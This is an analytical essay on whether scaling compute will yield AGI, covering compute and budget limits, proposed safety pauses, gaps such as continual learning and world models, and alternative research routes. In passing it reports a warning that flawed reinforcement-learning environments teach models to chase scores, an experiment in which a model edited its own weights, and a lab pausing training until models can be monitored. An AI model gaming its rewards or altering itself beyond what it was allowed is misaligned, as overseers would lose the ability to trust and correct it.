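The machines have arrived roughly on schedule, but the known training runs have fallen behind the forecast. It assumed fourfold growth a year from 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024, which would have put the largest run at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ by the end of 2026. Grok 4 was ahead of the forecast in 2025, but no known run since then has kept pace with it. Laboratories are evidently using their chips for other work, such as experiments and serving customers. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce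 them.

A harder problem is that training compute has grown twice as fast as the world's supply of new computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, so their compute could grow faster than the total if they took a larger share. If theirs grew fivefold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, a quarter share in 2025 would become half in 2026 and all in 2027. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the chip industry. Epoch AI expects this to slow progress within a few years unless chip production speeds up, which would take "dramatic economic changes".

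Laboratories could still enlarge their biggest training runs by giving them a larger share of research compute. Final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Raising that share to half would make the largest run five times bigger, but a laboratory can do this only once, and it would sustain growth for about another year.

### Crossing a very large cluster

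Training goes through text in batches, and the model must adjust its parameters after one batch before it starts the next. Within each batch, the data pass through every layer and back, and the chips must exchange results along the way. Adding chips allows larger batches, but increasing the batch size helps less and less beyond a certain point. A huge run therefore contains a long sequence of steps that adding chips cannot shorten.

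Epoch AI's assumptions allow a rough calculation for 2 × 10²⁹ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have 41 trillion parameters and read 820 trillion tokens, or 13.6 million batches of 60 million. If the number of layers grows with the cube root of model size, scaling up GPT-3's 96 layers gives about 590. In a very large cluster, each layer adds about 400 microseconds of delay per batch, so the delays alone come to

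13.6 million × 590 × 0.0004 seconds ≈ 37 days

The minimum training time grows as the two-thirds power of compute and would reach nine months at about 4 × 10³⁰ operations. Epoch AI's own range for the limit is 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² operations, well beyond anything planned for this decade. Spreading the run across the United States would add little time, because the sites need to exchange updates only once per batch. A fibre loop of 11,000 kilometres would add 0.11 seconds per batch, or 17 days over the whole run.

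The time needed to move data sets a less absolute limit that comes sooner. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, another Epoch AI paper finds that beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, current hardware spends more time moving data than calculating. Larger runs would still be possible but would waste a growing share of their cost.

### How far the money goes

Grok 4's final run would cost about $1.1 billion at a rent of $2 per chip-hour. If each fivefold increase in compute costs 3.5 times as much, a given budget allows

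years = ln(budget / $1.1 billion) / ln 3.5

| Budget for the final run | Years of fivefold growth after Grok 4 | Year reached | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1.8 | 2027 | 9 × 10²⁷ |
| $100 billion | 3.6 | 2029 | 1.6 × 10²⁹ |
| $1 trillion | 5.4 | 2030 | 3 × 10³⁰ |

Every tenfold increase in the budget allows only 1.8 more years of growth. If final training runs continue to use a tenth of research compute, a company that spends $100 billion on a final run will spend $1 trillion on research compute. Epoch AI estimates that total AI capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year. That is roughly 3% of American GDP, although some of the spending is outside the United States.

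Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. Without revenue from customers, the proceeds would last about two years if spending held steady at $40 billion a year, or just under one year if it kept quadrupling annually.

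Whether spending can keep growing depends mainly on revenue from customers. People around the world earn about $60 trillion a year for their work, and Epoch AI argued in 2024 that investing trillions would make sense if AI could do a substantial part of that work. But investors have to pay for the largest training run before they know what it will produce. If each generation of models earns enough to pay for the next, growth could continue to 2030. Otherwise, fivefold growth will probably end around 2028 or 2029, before the other limits stop it.

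### Brakes that companies choose

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons growth might deviate from its trend. In late 2026, the laboratories themselves began proposing limits.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of 1.2 in six weeks. Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments and can keep installing chips during the delay. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can check either date, but concedes that the schedule probably did change, because Anthropic had disclosed the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A delay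 this short hardly matters to the scale-up view unless Anthropic extends it.

Dario Amodei also wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes the plan, which would let a government agency extend the wait considerably. The rule would not limit the size of training runs, and a laboratory could keep buying chips and training models with help from its older ones. If new generations came every six months, a 75-day wait would keep each one out of this research for about 40% of its time as the newest model. The rule would therefore slow AI's contribution to better methods much more than it would slow scaling.

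OpenAI's proposal would affect scaling more directly. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree not to pass certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* adds that the first test should be whether people can monitor the model, and discloses that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. OpenAI has not proposed a number, but its best internal model had already reached a loss of 0.732 on the company's own test set, so a limit of 0.70 would be close.

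A cap on loss would stop a laboratory from improving its pretrained model past a certain point, whether it used a larger computer or a better algorithm. A more efficient algorithm would only get it to that point sooner. The cap would not restrict reinforcement learning. According to IT之家, Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining could therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning, and that flawed training environments can teach models to chase scores. The same cap would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, although o3 is more capable.

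A limit on training compute would hold back developers who rely on scale and favor those who find a way to do without it. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some strong models, and since June the company has recommended 10²⁵, according to IT之家. Amodei prefers thresholds based on what a model can do. These would apply to every route to AGI, provided tests can detect the relevant abilities, and a regulator could use them to stop a large run outright. But none of these limits would slow the field much if only one or two companies observed them.

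### If growth slows and AGI has not arrived

Suppose that in 2030 the largest training run anyone can afford is 10²⁹ operations, and that AGI would take 10³¹ with that year's methods. If compute grew fivefold a year and methods became three times as efficient each year, laboratories would close the hundredfold gap in 1.7 years. If budgets stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper, and closing the gap would take 3.1 years. If methods also improved only 1.5-fold a year, which is possible because research itself needs compute, it would take 5.7 years. If chips stopped getting cheaper as well, it would take more than 11 years.

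A slowdown would therefore delay AGI through scaling without ruling it out, and the first AGI could still be the largest system ever trained. But the delay would give researchers more time to develop other methods. If breakthroughs like the transformer continued at the past rate of one in eleven years, the chance of another within ten years would be about 60%.

Reaching 10²⁹ operations without AGI would also make it more likely that today's systems lack an ability that more compute doesn't provide, because a scaled-up version of them now seems most likely to succeed between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸. Some people would conclude instead that AGI simply needs even more compute.

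## Abilities that scale may not supply

Critics of the scale-up view, some of whom helped found modern deep learning, argue that today's models have shortcomings that more compute would not fix. They say the models need far too many examples, don't learn anything lasting from their work, lack a usable model of the physical world, fail at some easy tasks, and only recombine what people have already written. Any one of these shortcomings would mean that descendants of today's systems are not enough for AGI if AGI requires the missing ability and further training can't supply it.

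### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and did as much as anyone to make scaling its strategy. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that he did not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

One of his examples is driving, which a teenager picks up after about ten hours of practice. Florida requires 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven over 130,000 times as far. That exaggerates the gap, because many of Waymo's miles come from carrying passengers and the teenager has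 already spent sixteen years learning to see. But the gap is about as large for language, where DeepSeek's V4 was trained on 75,000 times as much as a 30-year-old has encountered.

Evolution could account for part of the difference. Sutskever accepts this for seeing and moving, which animals have needed for hundreds of millions of years. But our ancestors never needed to program, and people still learn to do it quickly and reliably. He takes this as a sign that people have a better learning algorithm as well as useful inborn knowledge. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since programming may draw on older abilities such as language and planning.

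Sutskever compares two students who both do very well in programming contests, one after 10,000 hours of practice and the other after 100. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Models are like the first, he says, because laboratories train them on every contest problem they can find and then generate more. He suspects that people learn faster partly because they have what RL researchers call a value function, a running sense of how well things are going. A learner driver knows at once that a turn went badly, whereas a reasoning model in training usually gets no feedback until its attempt is over. But he also says that anything a value function achieves is possible without one, only more slowly. If so, more compute could make up for this particular shortfall.

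Models also learn from the text in front of them while they work, and they need far fewer examples to do so. The best test of this is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. About 500 members of the public played the games, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, calculated the median number of actions among those who finished each level. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected the gap between people and machines on this measure to persist.

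Action counts don't include the text Astra trained on beforehand or the reasoning it did between moves. Still, a model that needed trillions of examples in training can evidently learn an unfamiliar game from very few. A laboratory can train a model once and then copy it as often as it likes, so where data is plentiful, poor sample efficiency mainly makes training more expensive. It remains an obstacle in work that leaves few records, and for anything the model has to learn after training.

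### Learning that lasts

Astra's parameters don't change when it works something out in one of these games. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares language models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. A model can use what it learned in training and what is in its current text, but it loses that text when the session ends.

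Sutskever thinks the usual idea of AGI understates the importance of continual learning. He told Patel that, by a strict reading of the term, a human being is not an AGI, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on learning along the way. He imagines a superintelligence that starts out like a brilliant 15-year-old, eager to become a programmer or a doctor.

An agent can store what it learns in two places, which *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) expresses in one formula:

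(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, s for everything the surrounding software stores (notes, saved skills, records of past cases), e for new experience, and U for the update procedure. Most deployed agents change s but not θ.

If a developer keeps training a model, new lessons overwrite old ones stored in the same parameters. Researchers described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. If the software instead keeps everything in the text the model reads, the computation grows much faster than the text. A standard transformer needs about a hundred times as many comparisons between tokens for a text ten times as long. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans + MIRAS*, try to avoid this growth with a memory that the model updates as it reads.

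Remembering is also easier than learning. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that many memory tests supply a history and then ask questions about it, which shows whether a system can look things up but not whether it has become better at anything. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested for improvement directly. They gave agents series of related problems and ran each agent both with and without its memory of earlier ones. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing table names, using up to 15 exploratory queries per question. Halfway through, someone renames the tables. The benchmark scores the gain from memory as

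gain = (score with memory − score without) / (best possible score − score without)

So if an agent needs 12 queries without memory and 9 with it, and the ideal is none, its gain is 25%.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history left in its text, gained about that much, 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it had to keep its own notes, and a more elaborate memory system called ACE gained only 8.6% while costing more than any other. Agents often stuck to early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong. The models are now several versions old, but it matters that purpose-built memory did not beat keeping the full history, because keeping the full history gets so expensive.

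*Continual Learning Exam* tested newer models on more ordinary work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in one job. Later assignments build on earlier ones, and an agent must pass each to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure. An agent with a constant 76% chance of passing any assignment it reached would do about as well, passing 47% of the assignments and completing 25% of the tasks. On these totals, Opus 5 shows no sign of improving with experience. Later assignments may be harder, though, which could hide some learning, and the exam has no run without memory to compare against.

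Google researchers are trying to update a model's parameters, θ, without making it forget what it learned earlier. In the method of Behrouz and colleagues, a model alternates between waking and sleeping. While awake, it holds new information in components that change quickly. During sleep, it takes no input. It opens up unused parameters for the new knowledge, trains them to reproduce what the fast components hold, and then practises on examples it has generated. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reports that a model that learned to translate one unfamiliar language after another lost almost nothing of the earlier ones, while models trained with conventional methods forgot them. It also recalled material from texts of up to ten million tokens. The mathematics experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, and nobody has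 yet shown that the method works in frontier models or over months of varied work.

A cruder approach is to let a model edit parameters directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 27-billion-parameter model was given its own weights and some graded practice problems, but no training tools. Its best edit raised its score on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions, and three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. In another experiment, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. A change that small is more likely to have released an ability the model already had than to have taught it new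 mathematics.

Defenders of scaling can reply that lasting learning may not need new parameters. Ten million tokens would hold everything a person hears and reads in about eight months, at 30,000 words a day. Better record-keeping can also help a lot. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra at its highest effort scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 98.6% when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. And a company that retrains its models every few months on records of the models' work already has a slow form of continual learning. But retraining mostly teaches a model what many customers have in common, and doesn't help much with the peculiarities of one office, which are much of what a new employee learns in the first months.

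### A model of the physical world

Transformer reports that Yann LeCun said, before he left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." LeCun shared a Turing Award for helping to develop deep learning. He thinks a mind needs a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions, and that people build theirs mostly by watching and handling things. Text leaves out most of what people learn this way, because writers don't explain what every reader has known since infancy.

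LeCun often backs this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, for a total of roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens come to about the same number of bytes. If he is right to count bytes this way, children learn from about as much data as models do, but of a different kind. That would weaken the complaint about sample efficiency and strengthen the one about text.

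Predicting a sequence well doesn't guarantee an accurate model of whatever produced it. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi routes through Manhattan. The model gave legal directions nearly every time, but the street map implied by its answers included many streets that do not exist. Its directions also became much worse when the researchers forced detours.

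Training on video may not teach a model physical laws, even at larger scale. Bingyi Kang, Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), using simulated balls that moved and collided according to simple laws. Larger models trained on more video became very accurate for speeds and sizes within the range they had seen, but they still failed outside it. They seemed to copy the most similar training example instead of applying a law. Later commercial systems are more capable. Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked video models to solve small mazes by generating a clip of the solution. Given ten tries at each maze, Veo 2 solved 14% of them and its successor, Veo 3, solved 78%. But solving a drawn maze requires no mechanics, so this test doesn't show whether newer models have overcome the failure Kang's team found.

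LeCun's own design predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next and skips details such as how each leaf on a tree will move. Meta trained one such model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms that used it to plan could pick up and place objects they had never encountered. This is encouraging for his approach and for learning a particular task from few examples, although moving an object across a table is much simpler than running a kitchen. V-JEPA 2 is also a large neural network trained on an enormous amount of data, so it is more an alternative to text prediction than to scaling.

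The models LeCun criticizes no longer learn from text alone. *FlowBench* (2026) tests judgments of distance and position in photographed and simulated scenes. On real scenes, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category. It correctly answered 94.2% of questions about relative position, compared with 87.2% for people, and 85.6% of questions involving a distance threshold, compared with 71.3%. It has no special machinery for geometry. People were still more accurate than all the base models on simulated scenes. The human sample was small, and people and models answered different subsets of the questions. The researchers say they cannot tell whether scale, data or something else explains the models' success.

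ARC-AGI-3 provides similar evidence. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* listed a failure it called "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model correctly noticed what one action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. Astra instead wrote down objects, positions and rules in a compact notation it had made up, and used these notes to plan. In a version of the test that let it run code, it built small simulators of the games and checked their predictions against what happened. Such a simulator is a world model in LeCun's sense because it predicts the results of actions. But the games take place in a small grid where the same action always has the same effect.

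The objection is therefore weaker than it was if AGI is defined by intellectual work. A system could meet that definition without being able to fold laundry, but it would need enough physical understanding to design a bracket or spot a dangerous instruction in a laboratory protocol. The results on mazes, grids and photographs don't settle whether models have that much.

### Getting easy things right every time

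Sutskever describes a failure that many programmers will recognize. A model fixes one bug but introduces another, and when told about the new bug, it fixes that one and brings back the first. An assistant that performs very well on average but might fail at any task needs constant supervision, and even rare mistakes add up over a long job.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often the best models fail at elementary tasks. Their test has 544 questions, grouped in families of four close variants. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the strict score, which counts a family only if the model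 answers all its variants correctly on repeated tries, the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one success in several tries was enough, all five scored 100%.

Some drop is unavoidable, because passing a family of four variants with four tries at each takes sixteen correct answers. If a model was right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would pass 61% of families. The actual figure is 86%, which means that its errors cluster on the same questions. A model that misreads a picture is likely to misread it again. A person who made a careless slip on one question in a hundred would score about the same, 85%, but would miss different questions each time and could catch most of the slips by checking.

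Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text or symbols, presumably because a model cannot use reasoning to recover a detail it did not perceive. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found the same weakness with 2,876 questions chosen because people find them easy, on tasks ranging from reading text in images to following moving objects.

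Some evidence suggests that continued development is closing this gap. Among 12 leading models from three companies, strict scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, and the weaker models include the small, fast ones that companies sell for routine use. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that frontier models improved significantly on the exam over six months. Some of that improvement may come from how the team chose its questions. It kept a question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong in four tries, and some of those failures would have been bad luck that a later model didn't repeat. The same rule makes the exam harder than everyday use, because it selects questions that models had already gotten wrong.

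### New ideas

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on cases similar to their training examples and poorly beyond them. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, similarly distinguishes skill from intelligence, which he defines as the ability to pick up a skill nobody prepared the system for. He argues that a system can acquire any particular skill if its developers supply enough practice, so having a skill is weak evidence of intelligence. On this view, a larger model covers more cases but is no better at unforeseen ones.

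The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark was meant to test AI systems on unforeseen tasks, and early results suggested that scale might not supply the ability to handle them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. In September, Astra reached 99.9% in its best run, using OpenAI's own memory software. There was also a way to score highly without a larger or better-trained model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho that scored 100% on the public games in July by having a model write an executable simulation of each game and test it against everything seen so far. The public games are a weaker test because developers can study them in advance.

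Tycho and Astra both succeeded by writing down explicit rules, which partly supports Marcus's preference for symbolic methods. But a large network seems able to supply the symbolic part itself. Nobody had to build the rules in, and Astra invented its own notation even in the standard version of the test, where it had no code interpreter.

ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalization but does not call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Mathematics is a better place to look for new ideas, because the problems are real and the best mathematicians have already tried them. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known question in geometry. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which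 asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result.

The same day, Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, and this governs how the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and independent groups confirmed it within a day. Hardly anyone had expected this. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might arrive in 2050, and skilled forecasters gave only a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

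Whether these proofs contain new ideas is partly for mathematicians to judge, and they have only begun to read them. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many things "that people had toyed with" but never put together. This is roughly the recombination Marcus describes. Keating's first impression of the full proof was that its ideas were completely different.

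Recombination may have been enough in any case. In March, Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas nobody had linked before. The second would be a recombination of known ideas. If recombination can settle a problem that defeated mathematicians for 167 years, then being able only to recombine is no longer much of a limit on models, at least in mathematics. A good deal of admired human work could also be described as recombination.

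The proofs do not show that a model can choose a promising approach or pose the question by itself. According to Alpöge's account in International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Claude also did not have to pose the question. A model would have to do so to pass Hassabis's test of rediscovering general relativity, because in 1911 nobody had written down the statement to be proved.

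### Beyond work that a program can check

Mathematics suits today's AI systems unusually well because a program can check the result. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A wedding plan is harder to check because the wedding happens only once, complaints come afterwards, and guests disagree about what went wrong.

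Sutskever suspects that laboratories widen this gap by accident, because researchers who want good scores on release day build practice tasks that resemble the tests. If models also generalize poorly from one kind of task to another, they will do better on the tests than in real use. This explanation fits the lack of any speed-up on WeirdML's unusual problems. It fits Astra less well, unless OpenAI trained it on many games like those in ARC-AGI-3, which outsiders can't rule out.

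*Continual Learning Exam* offers a rough comparison, since its assignments come from 89 occupations in fields such as law, healthcare and design. Clearing fewer than half the levels looks poor beside a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the work might be very good and still fail, because each level has 27 criteria on average. If a submission has to meet every one, an agent with an independent 99% chance on each would pass 76% of the levels it attempts, the same rate that reproduces Opus 5's totals. The exam also leaves out the parts of those jobs that experts would argue about, such as whether a design is any good, because it needs criteria with one definite answer.

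Success in mathematics shows that current methods can produce results beyond their training examples when errors are easy to detect. Nobody has an equally convincing demonstration in a field where errors are hard to detect. The evidence that the ability carries over to such fields is thin, partly because poor performance in them is hard to distinguish from poor measurement.

### What moved each gap

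As companies built stronger models, the models became more reliable on simple questions, better at spatial judgement, and better at solving mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. These gains came only partly from scale in the narrow sense, because developers changed several things at once, including model size, reinforcement learning, data and the length of reasoning. Detailed visual perception has also improved, but it still lags well behind the other abilities.

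A bigger network was not enough for unfamiliar games, which models solved by writing explicit rules and using software that preserved their earlier reasoning. Success in mathematics depended on reasoning trained with reinforcement learning and on proofs that a computer could check. These additions are smaller changes than a new kind of AI would be, and each worked by getting more out of a large trained network. They support the claim that descendants of today's systems could become the first artificial general intelligence, but they give less support to the idea that compute and small refinements will be enough.

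Two gaps between AI models and people have barely narrowed. Training a model still takes tens of thousands of times as much text as a person needs, and deployed models still don't build lasting skill from their own work. The first gap mostly adds expense. The second is a more serious threat to the scale-up view, because a competent person gets better at a job over months, and many jobs depend on that improvement. Longer memory and frequent retraining might be good enough substitutes for this kind of learning. If they aren't, models could need something like Google's sleep method, which a laboratory could add to its existing large models, or a different way of learning altogether.

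## Routes that would overtake scaling

Well-known AI researchers lead several well-funded companies that are looking for a different way for AI to learn. The scale-up view would be wrong if one of these companies reached AGI first, either with a system not descended from today's models or with far less computation.

### Learned world models

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) in Paris. He still considers large language models a dead end, as Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports. His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A generative video model learns to produce the next frame pixel by pixel. JEPA instead turns an earlier frame x and a later frame y into short lists of numbers, and learns to predict the second list from the first. Training reduces the error

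‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

where E is the network that summarizes a frame and P the one that predicts. The obvious danger is that E gives every frame the same summary, which makes the error zero and teaches the model nothing. LeJEPA, a version that LeCun and Randall Balestriero introduced in November 2025, prevents this with a penalty that forces the summaries to spread out in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud.

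In May 2026, LeCun, Balestriero and David Klindt proved under what conditions such summaries match reality. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), LeJEPA recovers the hidden causes of what it sees, such as an object's position and speed, if those causes follow a Gaussian distribution and the training data cover the possible states evenly. The researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm with two joints. The summaries accounted for about 95% of the variation in the true joint angles when the data covered the arm's positions evenly, but never more than half when the data came from an arm pursuing a goal. This is a problem for a company that wants robots to learn on the job, because a working robot collects data while pursuing goals. A companion study found current world models brittle.

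AMI raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before it was three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The measured reductions in computation so far are small. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that VL-JEPA, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that LeCun's group published in December 2025, matched the best 2-billion-parameter models at understanding images with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. That is useful but far short of a hundredfold reduction. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, has warned that the company is starting with fundamental research and won't have a product in three months, and in September it was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

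A world model can also be just another large network. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a transformer pretrained on text, images, video and 3D scenes, and the company reports that the model improves with more training compute. AMI's first funding round could also pay for a training run about the size of Grok 4's, at the rental prices used earlier.

To show that JEPA is a better route to AGI, AMI would need a model that learns mostly from video and action and plans long, unfamiliar tasks better than a language model trained with the same compute. Some of those tasks would have to be abstract, like entering a new market. Transformer reports that advocates expect world models to extend to such planning, but that simulating outcomes before acting has so far worked only for fairly short, specific tasks.

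### Learning mainly from experience

David Silver, who played a central role in AlphaGo at DeepMind, left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he and Sutton called in April 2025 for AI that learns from its own experience over months or years instead of from human knowledge.

Much of this work builds on temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto described in the 1980s. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of how well things will go from situation s. After each step it receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′, and corrects the old estimate:

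V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + V(s′) − V(s)]

Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 60%, makes a move, and then estimates it at 50%. With α at 0.1, it lowers its estimate for the earlier position to 59%. It has learned before the game ends, an ability Sutskever thinks reasoning models lack.

AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, became superhuman at chess and Go through self-play, without seeing any human games. But it had the exact rules, could play millions of games quickly, and always found out who had won. Tasks outside games rarely offer any of these advantages. A good simulator would help, but Sutton thinks none can be good enough. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations for as long as it runs. They call synthetic data "a big mistake".

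The two founded Oak Lab in July 2026. Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few little-used units in a network. The best published evidence for the algorithm, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Sutton and colleagues, 2024), concerns a different problem. It shows that ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn new tasks, and that the resets preserve this ability. The resets could still erase old skills, because a unit that is little used now may hold one.

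Oak Lab eventually hopes to build a trillion-parameter agent that can learn and plan while it acts, using only 20 watts, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agests*. At six operations per parameter, each learning step would take 6 × 10¹² operations. An H100 running at top speed could do about two such steps a second for every 20 watts used, including power for cooling and networking. In practice it would do far fewer, because chips are much less efficient when training on one experience at a time.

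Ineffable is less frugal. It was worth $5 billion by September 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*), and it uses Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips through Google Cloud (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). Either company could make its case with an agent that starts with little human text, keeps improving for months in an open-ended setting, and retains its early skills. Neither is publicly known to have such an agent.

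### Networks joined to symbolic programs

The hybrid systems that Marcus favours have the best results so far. One example is AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues describe in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024). It combines a program that deduces consequences by fixed rules with a language model that suggests extra points and lines to draw. If the program deduces everything it can without solving the problem, the model adds a point or line and the program tries again. On 30 olympiad problems, the program alone solved 14 and the combination solved 25. The language model had about 150 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3.

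That is an enormous saving, but people had already written down a complete set of rules for geometry, which nobody has done for work like running a hospital ward. In the more recent successes on unfamiliar games, a large model wrote the rules itself, so the hybrid still depended on scale. Large laboratories already add symbolic tools to their existing models, which may be why no well-known company is devoted to this route. A hybrid would overtake scaling only if a small network and a symbolic program could together handle work whose rules nobody has written down.

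*Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a theoretical case for a related design, in which a router sends each task to a specialist. A single model that learns from N examples with D independent features has an error of about N^(−1/D). If the tasks divide into K kinds with at most d features each, the specialists' error is about K·N^(−1/d), which shrinks far faster as N grows when d is much smaller than D. However, the argument assumes that the router is nearly perfect and that the single model discovers none of this structure, whereas large networks evidently discover a good deal of it. The failures of agent teams on step-by-step planning also suggest that much of the difficulty lies in dividing up real work.

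### A brain in a basement

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes predicts that language models will never found a billion-dollar business without human help, which is the sort of thing he requires of AGI. He expects a different algorithm to do it with "shockingly little compute". He defends the old "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, in which a small group suddenly builds a superintelligence on modest hardware.

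Byrnes's model for AGI is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He describes it as a nearly uniform learning algorithm with about 100 million repeating units, which starts from random settings. People invented farming, science and computers with the same brain design, and a person can learn to pilot an unfamiliar robot with a few hours of practice. Byrnes thinks an AGI of this kind would learn new jobs in the same way.

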